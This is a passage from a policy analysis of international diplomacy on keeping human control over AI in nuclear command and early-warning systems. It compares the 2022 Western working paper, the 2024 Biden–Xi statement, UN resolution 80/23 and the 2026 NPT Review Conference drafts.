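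In 2024, China accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the second half of the entry would go further. The phrase "the ability to assess any AI output" invites questions about early warning and data processing. China may not want to answer them while it is expanding its arsenal and relies on mobile launchers that an enemy must not find. A Chinese drafter might therefore leave that half out from the start.

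The United States could raise a similar objection for a different reason. An officer with a few minutes to read a picture fused from hundreds of sensors cannot check each model's output. If the entry requires a real ability to assess those outputs, some present or planned warning software might not comply. Washington could ask for "appropriate" human assessment, which each state would interpret for itself. Britain and France would instead worry that a narrow entry could look like a retreat from the broad wording on human control they supported in the 2022 paper. Either might also object to any wording that seemed to call for disclosure about its procedures. France, as chair, might prefer to spend the time on fissile material and testing.

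Translation is another problem. In English, to control something usually means to direct it, but the French *contrôle* and the Russian *kontrol* often mean checking or monitoring. Under a careless translation, an officer who could watch a system but not stop it might count as controlling it. The drafters would need to agree on the meaning in each language and then make sure the four texts matched.

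The easiest compromise is to delete everything after "nuclear weapons". The definition would then have the same scope as the Biden–Xi sentence and leave out warning and decision support. It would still give Russia, Britain and France a shared definition with the United States and China, but it would not do what Jiang wants. The five could instead print two definitions side by side, or list the points they disagree on. That would be less impressive as a joint product but more useful for understanding what each government means. Judging by the five's record, any of these could take years. If they present the glossary to a Review Conference, as they usually do, the next regular one is in 2031.

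### Is this a good route?

The best argument for the P5 process is that it includes Russia, Britain and France, which a US–China agreement leaves out. Neither the United States nor China can be comfortable about AI in nuclear command if Russia has made no commitments. Britain and France have smaller arsenals, but the European Council on Foreign Relations thinks their participation may help to bring in China, which has traditionally opposed nuclear agreements with the United States. The Trump administration has also shown some interest in the forum. The US commentary in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* reports that when members of Congress asked in March 2026 about direct talks with Russia or China, the State Department's Thomas DiNanno answered that the United States planned to engage through the P5 process.

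The other attraction of the P5 process is China's record in it. China led work on the glossary for years, pressed for a longer second edition and revived the conferences after two years without any. This partly supports the claim that China is more willing to commit itself in multilateral settings, but definitions and meetings place few limits on it. A promise on fissile material would limit what China can build, and Hoell and Persbo found in 2020 that it was the only one of the five without a moratorium on production for weapons. China might therefore lead work on defining AI terms and still refuse a rule about its early-warning systems.

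Critics of the process usually object to its secrecy. Outside observers know little about the meetings, and Browne has called the group he first proposed "a cartel". Officials answer that they brief those who ask, as they have done since 2015 for the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve non-nuclear states that includes Japan and Germany. For AI, secrecy may at first help more than it hurts. No government will explain its warning software in public, but it might say a little more in a closed meeting. A commitment to human control, however, can reassure other countries only if they have seen it.

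The five vetoes are a more serious problem, and recent experience counts against the main reply, Countryman's argument that a determined chair could overcome them. He wanted Britain to schedule nine or ten meetings a year, allow no state to veto a topic and bring back senior officials for the final session. Britain had convened two meetings by the Review Conference, and Shah describes it as cautious about widening the agenda or involving more senior officials. A chair can propose a subject and offer to do the work, but it cannot make the other states send officials with authority. The process was never meant to be a negotiating body, and Shah warns against treating it as one, so a request to exchange views on AI fits it much better than a request for rules.

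Many non-nuclear states also distrust the process because they see it as a way for five countries to manage their arsenals instead of reducing them. To them, a glossary entry on AI could look like another substitute for disarmament. An official from the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six non-nuclear states that presses for disarmament, told Hoell and Persbo that the five "simply haven't done enough". But even critics of the pace want the meetings to continue. ExchangeMonitor's *NPT review conference president urges sustained dialogue among nuclear powers* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who had just presided over the Review Conference, called continued engagement among the five critical. The experts at the June 2024 roundtable thought that other countries should also take part in discussions on reducing the risks, in small or regional groups if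 larger forums proved impossible. That would give non-nuclear states some say before the five agreed among themselves on what human control means.

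## Human control of nuclear use, from the 2022 Western paper to the 2024 Biden–Xi statement

France, the United Kingdom and the United States, three of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, had already committed in writing to a broad version of human control. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for the August 2022 Review Conference, they promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The promise is the seventh of nine items on risk reduction, and the paper does not mention AI.

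The three governments offered these items as elements the whole conference might endorse. But the paper's opening paragraph condemned Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" against Ukraine. Russia could not have joined the paper as it stood, and China would have had to criticise a close partner to join it.

Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House in mid-2021, told ChinaTalk that he suggested a public promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions, and that Defense Department colleagues found the suggestion odd. He thinks the language got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because they had bigger things to worry about. Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, recalled in the same conversation that Britain and France followed the American review later that year. However,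 their joint paper with the United States is dated 29 July 2022, and the review came out in October. Vaddi may have been thinking of the order in which they were drafted. According to the Arms Control Association, Britain had already promised in June 2022 to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used.

### The offer to the five

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech on arms control in June 2023. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that he wanted a global accord barring AI from authorising nuclear use without a human in the decision loop. He also wanted a package of measures for the P5 process: a human in the loop for nuclear command and control, crisis channels among the five capitals, notification of missile launches, and openness about policy, doctrine and budgets. The U.S. State Department's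 *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* (2025), which seem to date from a 2024 preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, list these measures and report a lack of consensus.

This is the closest the public record comes to a P5 discussion of AI. It shows that the United States wanted the five to take up human control, but not that they ever debated it. Russia is the most likely obstacle. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, which he doesn't name. In their introduction to *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, an April 2024 interview with a senior State Department official, Kimball and Giacomo wrote that Russia was refusing arms control talks until Washington stopped supporting Ukraine. China may have had objections too, since the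 package included openness about doctrine and budgets.

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior State Department arms control official, invited China and Russia to match the Western promise. *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (Torode, 2024), the original Reuters report, quotes him as saying that such a statement would be "very welcome in a P5 context". This was more an invitation than a plan for negotiating a text, and China and Russia could have answered it with separate declarations.

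Dean also described the Western promise more narrowly than the 2022 paper had. In Fox News's fuller quotations, he said that only a human being would make the decision on nuclear employment, but did not mention the actions that inform or execute it. Sullivan's proposed global accord had been similarly narrow. But in June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that the United States wanted China to keep humans in the loop for action related to nuclear command and control, which is much wider. American officials seem to have used both versions without pointing out the difference.

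### How the Lima sentence came about

The bilateral effort had started badly at Woodside, California, in November 2023, when Biden met Xi and the Americans hoped to make progress on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* says the two sides set up no formal talks on the subject, though Biden's aides said Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official. The article describes the failure as unsurprising. The two governments had apparently held few direct conversations about military AI, and the United States had already made a unilateral commitment, which presumably left it with little to offer in return.

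Formal talks didn't help much in the months that followed. A Reuters report in BusinessLIVE (2024) described the official nuclear talks as stalled after a brief resumption, and said the May 2024 AI talks in Geneva were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, writes that Washington sent technical experts to Geneva while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. He is arguing for tighter controls, so his account may not be neutral, but Sullivan also concedes that Geneva produced no significant results.

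The Sullivan–Wang channel seems to have mattered more. On a background call before the Biden–Xi meeting, US officials traced the preparations to Sullivan's visit to Beijing in late August (White House, 2024). In September, China declined to endorse the Seoul military AI summit's text, which repeated the broad 2022 wording (AFP in Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024). On 16 November, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons while they were in Lima for the APEC summit. The other APEC members had no part in the statement.

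When reporters asked Sullivan that day whether China's position had changed, he replied that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, and left them "to fill in the gaps" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. The longer-term risk, he said, was that two countries with large nuclear and AI capabilities could agree on basically nothing in either field. He therefore valued the statement largely because China had agreed to it.

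Sullivan later said the negotiation took more than a year, while Vaddi says a couple of years, probably counting from an earlier start. Vaddi is also more modest about the result, which he calls "a much simpler, less expansive statement" than the American one. He says he wouldn't call it an agreement. In his view, the two sides got the same sentence into their readouts, the summaries that governments publish after a meeting, and he counts that as a win by the standards of US–China arms control.

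### Three readouts of one meeting

The two governments issued no joint document. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) has three consecutive sentences on AI. The first affirms the need to address AI risks, improve safety and cooperate. The second is the sentence on human control, and the third is about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

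China's main readout is longer than the American one but says less about AI. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces both. The Chinese readout includes the nuclear sentence and the part about cooperation, but does not mention military AI in general or the risks or safety of AI systems. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which the spokesperson of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued on 17 November, includes all of this in wording very close to the American text. China therefore confirmed the whole passage publicly, though it gave the nuclear sentence more prominence than the sentence on military AI.

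In all three readouts, the commitment on nuclear use doesn't mention AI, and only the surrounding text shows what the leaders had in mind. Read alone, the commitment would also rule out an automatic launch by a machine without AI.

### The two texts compared

| Question | Western working paper, 2022 | Lima statement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | France, the United Kingdom and the United States, politically | China and the United States, politically |
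| What does it control? | All critical actions that inform or carry out a decision on nuclear use | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| How strong is the verb? | "will maintain" | "affirmed the need to maintain" |
| What follow-up does it set? | None, beyond an offer to work with others on risk reduction | None |
| Which nuclear-armed states accept it? | The three that wrote it | China and the United States |

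The Lima text is narrower than the 2022 paper and uses a softer verb, but China joined it, having never before made this statement with the United States. The United States is the only country that joined both texts. It kept its broader promise after Lima, so it gave up nothing by accepting the narrower wording.

The Lima sentence is not a later draft of the 2022 paragraph, so the difference between them can't show what Chinese negotiators struck out. Better evidence of a loss comes from a June 2024 report that Washington wanted a commitment about command and control. The commitment it got five months later covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

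If that report is right, the wording was diluted in talks between only two governments. The broader wording had first appeared at a conference of some 190 states, in a working paper. The three states that wrote the paper could keep the wording broad because they didn't need any other state's consent. The number of participants seems to matter less here than whether a reluctant state has to agree.

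### An early-warning example

Suppose a satellite records a bright flash over another country. An AI model has to classify the flash and could get it wrong. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says AI might misread space debris or a routine rocket launch as an attack. In this case, the model reports a missile launch. A second program compares the report with radar data and discards two readings it has flagged as faulty. A third ranks the possible responses by how long each would take. The president sees a single account of the event and a short list of options, and orders retaliation. Communications software then routes the order to the missile crews.

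The Lima sentence covers only the president's decision. A government could let the programs classify the flash, discard the readings and rank the options with nobody checking them, and still comply with it. The 2022 wording covers all three programs, because their work informs the decision, and the communications software, because it helps execute the order.

The 2022 wording doesn't ban AI from any of these steps. McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to summarise the principle as no AI in nuclear command systems. He expects AI to be used throughout the American systems and thinks early warning would benefit greatly. The 2022 promise requires a person with real control over each critical step. An analyst who can look at the raw satellite data and reject the model's classification would probably meet that requirement, while one who only clicks to pass the alert along is involved but has little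 control.

The word "critical" also leaves a large gap. A government could decide that discarding radar readings judged to be faulty is routine data cleaning, which the promise does not cover. But wrongly discarding a reading may be the hardest mistake for the president to notice, because the reading never appears on the screen.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes Chinese experts discussing these uses, including AI that screens warning data and gives commanders options. Some of them worry about scarce training data, deepfakes of senior leaders and data corrupted by an adversary. The US Defense Department thinks China is building sensors that would let it fire on warning of an attack, which is when fast data screening would be most valuable. A government that wants to remain free to use AI in these ways can comfortably accept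 the Lima sentence, but the 2022 wording would raise questions about each use.

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that errors can spread through a command system unnoticed even when people stay in the loop, a criticism that applies to both texts. The article recommends a ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch, modelled on civil nuclear safety. By 1986, American regulators had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. A ceiling would cover the whole chain, from the satellite to the missile crew, and would leave engineers free to decide where to use AI. But calculating the probability would require details that no nuclear-armed state is likely to share, so rivals would have to trust each other's figures without being able to check them.

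### Five national statements

The Arms Control Association collects the five states' own statements. The Russian one is an unofficial machine translation, so its exact wording is not very reliable.

| State | Statement | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| China | November 2025 arms control white paper: humans take "ultimate responsibility" and relevant weapons systems stay under human control | Weapons systems in general; nuclear decisions not singled out |
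| United States | Report to the 2026 Review Conference: a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use | Warning and advice, the decision, and carrying it out |
| France | Report to the 2026 Review Conference: recalls the 2022 working paper | As in 2022 |
| Russia | Report to the 2026 Review Conference: human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership | The whole nuclear field, but with no detail on which steps need a human |
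| United Kingdom | June 2022 defence AI strategy and the 2022 working paper | Political control at all times, and the steps covered in 2022 |

The Chinese white paper draws less on the Lima statement than on a UN speech that China's ambassador Zhang Jun gave eight months earlier, in March 2024. Zhang said that countries should keep relevant weapon systems under human control, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. The white paper repeats that line almost word for word. The line may cover more weapons than the Lima sentence, but it is less definite about who decides on nuclear use.

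The American wording has also changed. The 2022 posture review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report omits those four words. They may have been cut only for brevity, but without them, a human in the loop for "informing" a decision could mean one officer at the end of a long automated chain. Congress has endorsed a narrower version, which calls for positive human action only in executing the president's decisions. Still, the Trump administration repeated most of its predecessor's promise when it could easily have dropped the subject.

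These statements share the idea that people should have the final say, so none of the five would have to change its policy to join a statement saying so. They would still have to agree on the wording, and having a similar national policy evidently doesn't make a government willing to sign a common text. Russia included its assurance in its national report but still objected to language on AI at the 2026 Review Conference.

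A joint statement would be useful even if every government has already made the promise, because each decides what its own statement means and can revise it without consulting anyone. With a common text, the others could at least ask about a shared sentence. How much they would learn depends on the text's scope, since only the 2022 wording would commit China and Russia on early warning and decision support, which their national statements leave open. The national statements make a five-power version of the Lima sentence easier to draft, but they give little reason to expect agreement on the broader 2022 wording.

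### Why China accepted the sentence in Lima

All the first-hand accounts of the negotiation are American, and Sullivan declined on the day to speak for China's reasoning. Any explanation of it therefore rests on indirect evidence.

The best-supported explanation for China's acceptance of the sentence is that it required China to give up little. The sentence didn't restrict AI in early warning or decision support, and it was consistent with what Zhang had already told the United Nations. Other governments have also readily made similar statements. India, for example, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. McGuire thinks nuclear use is "likely a class of one", meaning that both governments would not willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military capability. If so, China's acceptance is weak evidence that it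 would accept anything more demanding. But this explanation can't be complete. Sullivan writes that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", and a sentence that required China to give up nothing should not have needed a year of work.

Attention from the two leaders probably helped at the end. A summit gives officials a deadline, and Lima was the last one before Biden left office. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that he wanted to cement the gains he had made with Xi. But the two leaders had also met at Woodside with the same subject on the agenda, and that attempt failed. By the time of Lima, Sullivan and Wang had had another year of contact, and the request may have been narrower.

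The absence of third parties also mattered, mainly because Russia had no veto, but it did not necessarily make the sentence more attractive to Beijing. By Sullivan's account, the bilateral setting was itself a difficulty, because talks with Washington on AI and nuclear security would create a difference between China's position and Russia's. In a five-power statement, China could have accepted the sentence together with Russia, if Russia had been willing.

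On this evidence, the best explanation for China's agreement is that it had to give up little, and the bilateral setting explains why Russia didn't block the sentence. The episode is also evidence, though not decisive, against the claim that China is more willing to commit itself in multilateral settings. China rejected the broad wording in Seoul, in a long document with many participants, and accepted the narrow wording from one government two months later. Because the wording and the setting both changed, it is unclear which made the difference. A fairer test would have been to offer China the Lima sentence in the P5 process, without the rest of Sullivan's package.

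## General Assembly resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command systems

In 2025 Mexico brought the issue of human control over nuclear weapons to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text even if Russia, China or the United States opposes it. Resolution 80/23, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, covers far more than the sentence on the subject that Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima a year earlier. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it. The other three had abstained a month before in the First Committee, which votes on disarmament texts before the full Assembly.

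### How Mexico built the text

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 and submitted its draft on 15 October. The United Nations' catalogue entry for the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. Bolivia and Brazil joined later. None of these countries has nuclear weapons, though nuclear powers once tested weapons in Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

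When Mexico presented the draft on 30 October, it stressed how little the text would cost. The transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) has Mexico promising no new mechanism, no new process and no effect on the UN budget. (The UN makes these transcripts with speech recognition, often from an interpreter's words, so quotations from them are approximate.)

Mexico had also made concessions on content. At the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt said it had voted for the text but regretted that Mexico had given up "a considerable portion" of its ambition on disarmament and risk reduction. Egypt added that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported the text. Switzerland praised Mexico for making the text more focused and balanced to win more votes. Neither delegation said which provisions Mexico had dropped.

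Sponsors may therefore still weaken a text that needs only a majority if they want broader support. Mexico could probably have passed a stronger draft over the objections of all nine nuclear-armed states. It chose to weaken the draft, but none of the nine voted for it in the committee.

### What the Assembly adopted

The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has nine preambular paragraphs, which give reasons, and four operative ones, which set out what the Assembly wants. The preamble opens by stating that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody will use them, and that measures to reduce risk are no substitute.

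Two paragraphs then describe the danger from AI. According to the first, AI could reduce human control, distort the information that reaches decision-makers and shorten the time they have to respond, above all when they are deciding whether to launch. According to the second, the technology itself can malfunction, be hacked, carry biases from its training data and produce "hallucinations" (confident but false outputs). Any of these could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use.

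The preamble also quotes promises that nuclear-armed states have already made. It takes note of the Lima sentence and urges other states to make similar declarations. It attributes the broader 2022 promise only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States made it too. The last preambular paragraph covers the benefits of AI, and its examples all concern disarmament, such as verifying that states have dismantled weapons.

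The operative paragraphs use verbs of very different strength:

| Paragraph | Verb | What the Assembly wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demands | Human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons |
| 2 | Urges | Nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm human control of AI-enabled command systems and put it into practice, and to tell relevant forums about them voluntarily |
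| 3 | Stresses | The urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums should develop |
| 4 | Decides | To put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in 2026 |

The UN's press summary correctly reports that the Assembly "demanded" human control, a strong verb for a body that can only recommend. But the demand, in paragraph 1, names no state. Paragraph 2 names the nuclear-weapon states, a term that normally means the five in the NPT, but uses the weaker verb "urges". The request that they inform other forums is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security", so a government can decline it without ignoring the resolution.

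Paragraph 1 covers more than either earlier commitment. For example, the 2022 promise covers software that reroutes a launch order around a damaged relay station only if the rerouting counts as a "critical" action. Paragraph 1 covers such software whether or not the rerouting is critical, even if the software uses no AI. That could raise questions about older automatic systems such as Russia's Perimeter.

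However, the resolution doesn't define control or oversight, so a government could argue that an officer who reads a log of the rerouted messages an hour later is exercising oversight.

### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 6 November, which seems to be a mistake. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia had asked for votes on the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. Delegations voted separately on two paragraphs before voting on the whole draft.

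| Vote (for–against–abstaining) | First Committee, 31 October | General Assembly, 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Preambular paragraph on AI's technical limits | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| Paragraph 4, on the 2026 agenda | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |
| Whole text | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the nine states that voted against the whole text in December. Six were nuclear-armed states, and the others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The Central African Republic was apparently the only addition to the votes against since October. The summary doesn't name the 44 states that abstained.

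The nuclear-armed states gave these reasons in the committee:

| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text says too little about the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | The text is premature, its key terms have no agreed meaning, and nuclear-armed states should lead any discussion |
| Israel | Against | None |
| North Korea | Against | None |
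| China | Abstained | The text overstates the risks and touches on sensitive command systems |
| India | Abstained | The subject needs more study, and the text risks stigmatising a technology |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text leaves out other AI risks and ignores differences in what states disclose |

Israel and North Korea both spoke that week to explain their votes on other nuclear drafts, but chose not to speak on this one.

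### Objections to the substance

France spoke for the three Western nuclear powers in a statement that covered many drafts and included two sentences on this one. It said the three could not support the text because it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their 2022 promise in full.

Other governments also complained that the resolution said too little about AI's benefits. India said AI might improve nuclear command systems. Japan praised Mexico's revisions but abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia and Switzerland wanted more on the benefits but voted for the resolution. Switzerland abstained in the vote on the paragraph about technical limits, because it thought the wording confused the ordinary risks of digital systems with those specific to AI.

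The complaint about balance is fair, but it seems a weak reason to vote against the whole resolution. The preamble's examples of useful AI all concern disarmament, and it never mentions that a model might catch a false alarm. Australia, a close American ally, had much the same criticism and still thought the resolution sent an important signal. Governments that wanted only a more balanced text could have abstained, as Japan did.

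Pakistan, by contrast, said the text was too narrow, because AI-enabled decision support and fully autonomous weapons outside nuclear command systems could also escalate a conflict between nuclear-armed rivals. It voted for the paragraph on technical limits and for returning to the subject in 2026, so it objected to less of the content than its abstention suggests.

### Objections to the wording

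Russia argued that states have no shared definition of AI or of human control. Without shared definitions, it said, any declaration or commitment would be "speculative" and open to different interpretations. India made the same point more mildly. Switzerland supported the text but thought it paid too little attention to what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular.

The lack of agreed definitions is a real problem, as the example of the officer reading a log shows. But paragraph 3 calls for states to develop common understandings, work that Russia said had not been done. Russia could have supported that paragraph and asked to postpone the rest. Its vote against the whole text suggests that definitions were only part of its objection.

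China objected to the draft's scope. It called the principles and spirit partly "commendable" but complained that some paragraphs touched on sensitive issues such as nuclear command, control and communications. Unlike the Lima sentence, resolution 80/23 covers the systems around the decision to use nuclear weapons, including parts China has never publicly promised to keep under human control.

### Objections to the forum

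Russia also objected to having the discussion in the Assembly. It wanted states with nuclear weapons to conduct most of it, as part of broader talks on strategic stability, which deal with the incentives to strike first or build more weapons. China came close to this position when it said the text neglected the legitimate concerns of all parties, "particularly nuclear weapon states". Pakistan pointed out that these states differ in how much they disclose about their command systems.

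The three Western powers did not object to the forum in their joint statement. The United States came closer to objecting on 3 November, in its own remarks on the nuclear drafts as a group. It said the obstacle to disarmament was the conduct of China and Russia, not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". It also asked sponsors to submit their nuclear resolutions every two or three years instead of annually, whereas Mexico's text put a new item on the next year's agenda.

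### Why refuse a demand they say they already meet?

The three Western powers voted against a demand for human control, although they promised it in the same statement. The resolution may demand more than they had promised, since it drops the word "critical" and calls on nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on how they put human control into practice. Publishing a detailed account of who checks what could show an adversary where to interfere.

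This explanation fits China well, since China itself raised the issue of the text's scope. It fits the Western powers less well, because their 2022 promise was nearly as broad. If the words "command, control and communications systems" had been their main concern, they could have asked for a separate vote on paragraph 1, but no state did. Those powers may have wanted to avoid a recorded vote against human control, though, so this evidence is not decisive.

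Another possibility is that they object to other states setting rules for their nuclear forces. A government that accepts a "demand" from the Assembly concedes that countries without nuclear weapons have a say in how it commands its nuclear forces. The 2022 promise refers to "sovereign decisions", and France repeated those words when it explained the vote. In the same statement, the three powers denied that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons could contribute to customary international law. Most UN members support that treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

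Britain and France neither voted against nor abstained on a wider resolution about military AI the same day, so they evidently don't mind the Assembly discussing military AI in general. They seem to object when the subject is their own nuclear forces. The United States voted against both resolutions.

The voting record can't confirm or rule out the more cynical explanation, that the promises were never serious. A government that meant its promise but disliked the Assembly's involvement would have voted no and repeated the promise, and so would one that planned to automate quietly. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know how their command systems work, which none of these governments publishes.

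We think the Western powers most likely voted as they did because they object to outside rules, although they didn't give that reason for this vote. Russia gave it openly. For China, the wider scope probably mattered more.

### Broad content without the nuclear-armed states

The resolution is not legally binding. It covers the whole nuclear command system, and its main verb is much stronger than the Lima text's "affirmed the need". Follow-up is limited to a place on the 2026 agenda and information provided voluntarily, with no report or new body. Two nuclear-armed states supported the Lima sentence, but none supported this resolution in the committee.

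The resolution fell short because no state with a nuclear command system agreed to it, not because it was diluted. Mexico gave up some of its draft but kept the broad scope. A diplomat asking Beijing about AI in early warning could cite the resolution, which arguably covers the subject, whereas the Lima sentence doesn't. But China can answer that it abstained.

The vote gives only limited support to the claim that China is more willing to commit itself in multilateral settings. China was milder than the United States, praising part of the text and abstaining. In the month between the two votes, it also published its white paper promising human control of weapons systems. But it accepted nothing new in the Assembly, and it didn't vote for the resolution even though the text quoted China's own agreement with Washington. Abstaining allowed China to avoid opposing well over a hundred countries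 without making a commitment to them.

### Can a norm form without the states that have the weapons?

Defenders of such a resolution usually argue that a norm can form before the most important states accept it. A large majority of states sets a standard and repeats it, and governments that fall short have to explain themselves. Officials and legislators inside those governments can cite the standard when somebody proposes to automate a step in nuclear command. After enough years, governments find it embarrassing to abandon a policy that once looked optional.

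When Mexico presented the draft, it said only that the Assembly had to begin addressing the danger. Australia came closer to this argument when it called the resolution a "demand signal" for human control and for openness about nuclear policy. Zimbabwe wanted the nuclear-weapon states to answer for their conduct at NPT Review Conferences. Cuba, which also backed Mexico's text, made the full argument, but about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It said that each country that joins the treaty helps to delegitimise nuclear weapons.

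There is a little evidence that the resolution influenced the nuclear-weapon states. Paragraph 2 urged them to publish their policies and inform other forums. A few months later, France, Russia and the United States each included a statement on human control in their reports to the 2026 Review Conference. Russia's statement is the most interesting because Russia had dismissed such declarations as speculative in October. But France and the United States were repeating older promises, and nothing shows that any of the three acted because of the resolution.

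The objection to this norm is that it depends almost entirely on states that rejected it. Supporters often cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which took hold although China, Russia and the United States never joined. Many of the countries that joined had mines to destroy, so their conduct changed even without the great powers. By contrast, none of the original sponsors of resolution 80/23 has a nuclear command system to change. Australia acknowledged the difficulty when it said that the nuclear-weapon states are ultimately responsible for managing these risks, and it urged Mexico to keep talking to them.

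The recorded vote could even work against the norm. It shows who supports the standard, but it also puts six nuclear-armed governments on record as rejecting the text, and they can cite that record if anyone later claims that human control of command systems has become a legal duty. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risk and lists the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states among its limits. We think the norm argument is plausible over decades but offers little help with the systems that militaries are designing now.

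### The agenda item for 2026

Paragraph 4 of the resolution gave the sponsors a chance to try again in the session that opened in September 2026. It is unconfirmed whether a second text followed in the First Committee that autumn and, if so, how the nuclear-armed states voted on it.

The explanations of vote show the issues a revision would have to address. Switzerland wanted a clearer account of human control over nuclear weapons, concrete plans for follow-up and more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Iran, which voted in favour, hoped a later version would include its proposals. Egypt's regrets suggest it wants stronger language on disarmament, which would make the text harder for the nuclear-armed states to accept.

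Adding a paragraph on the benefits of AI for early warning would be a fairly minor change, and it might win over Japan and perhaps India. It would also test the only reason the three Western powers gave for voting against the resolution, since they would need a different reason to oppose the revised text.

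## The 2026 NPT Review Conference and the loss of its AI paragraph

Nearly five months after the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, the NPT's members met in New York for the treaty's eleventh Review Conference, which ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026. They again discussed human control of nuclear weapons, this time in a forum where the majority could not outvote the states that have the weapons. The first draft of the outcome document called for human control, but the last draft dropped the call. The conference failed to adopt that last draft because the United States and Iran could not agree on an unrelated paragraph.

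### How the conference negotiated

Do Hung Viet, the conference president, also controlled the drafting. He circulated his first text on 6 May to force delegations into substantive discussion while there was still time. Elbahtimy's *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026) calls such an early draft highly unusual.

Delegations commented on the text in sessions open to every member. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, many repeated wording they knew other states would reject. Viet then had to find a compromise or drop the paragraph.

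The open sessions were also slow. On 18 May the conference went through the second revision paragraph by paragraph. A machine-made transcript of that afternoon, the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), shows Viet telling delegates several times that he had heard enough positions and wanted compromise wording. When they finished paragraph 6, he pointed out that about 85 remained. By the end of the afternoon they were discussing paragraphs 10 to 14. The AI paragraph was number 59, so at that pace they would have needed about three more sessions to reach it.

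Later sessions were apparently closed to the public. When Viet issued his third revision on 21 May, he ruled out another paragraph-by-paragraph reading and asked delegations not to try to improve the text. They could still meet him privately.

Accounts disagree on how many drafts there were. Viet spoke of four versions, and Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, also count four, starting on 28 April. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, count five, which is correct if the count includes the original "zero draft" as well as the four revisions. Viet was probably counting only the revisions. The 28 April date seems to be a mistake, since the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) dates the zero draft to 6 May.

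### The AI wording, draft by draft

The fullest version of the wording comes from *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an anonymous side-by-side comparison of two of the drafts. It is not an official record and is marked as unverified, but it is probably accurate because its text matches the phrases that the Arms Control Association, the United Nations and Elbahtimy quote from the same drafts.

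| Draft | Date | Human control | AI and other emerging technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times | Measures to reduce the risks, with examples |
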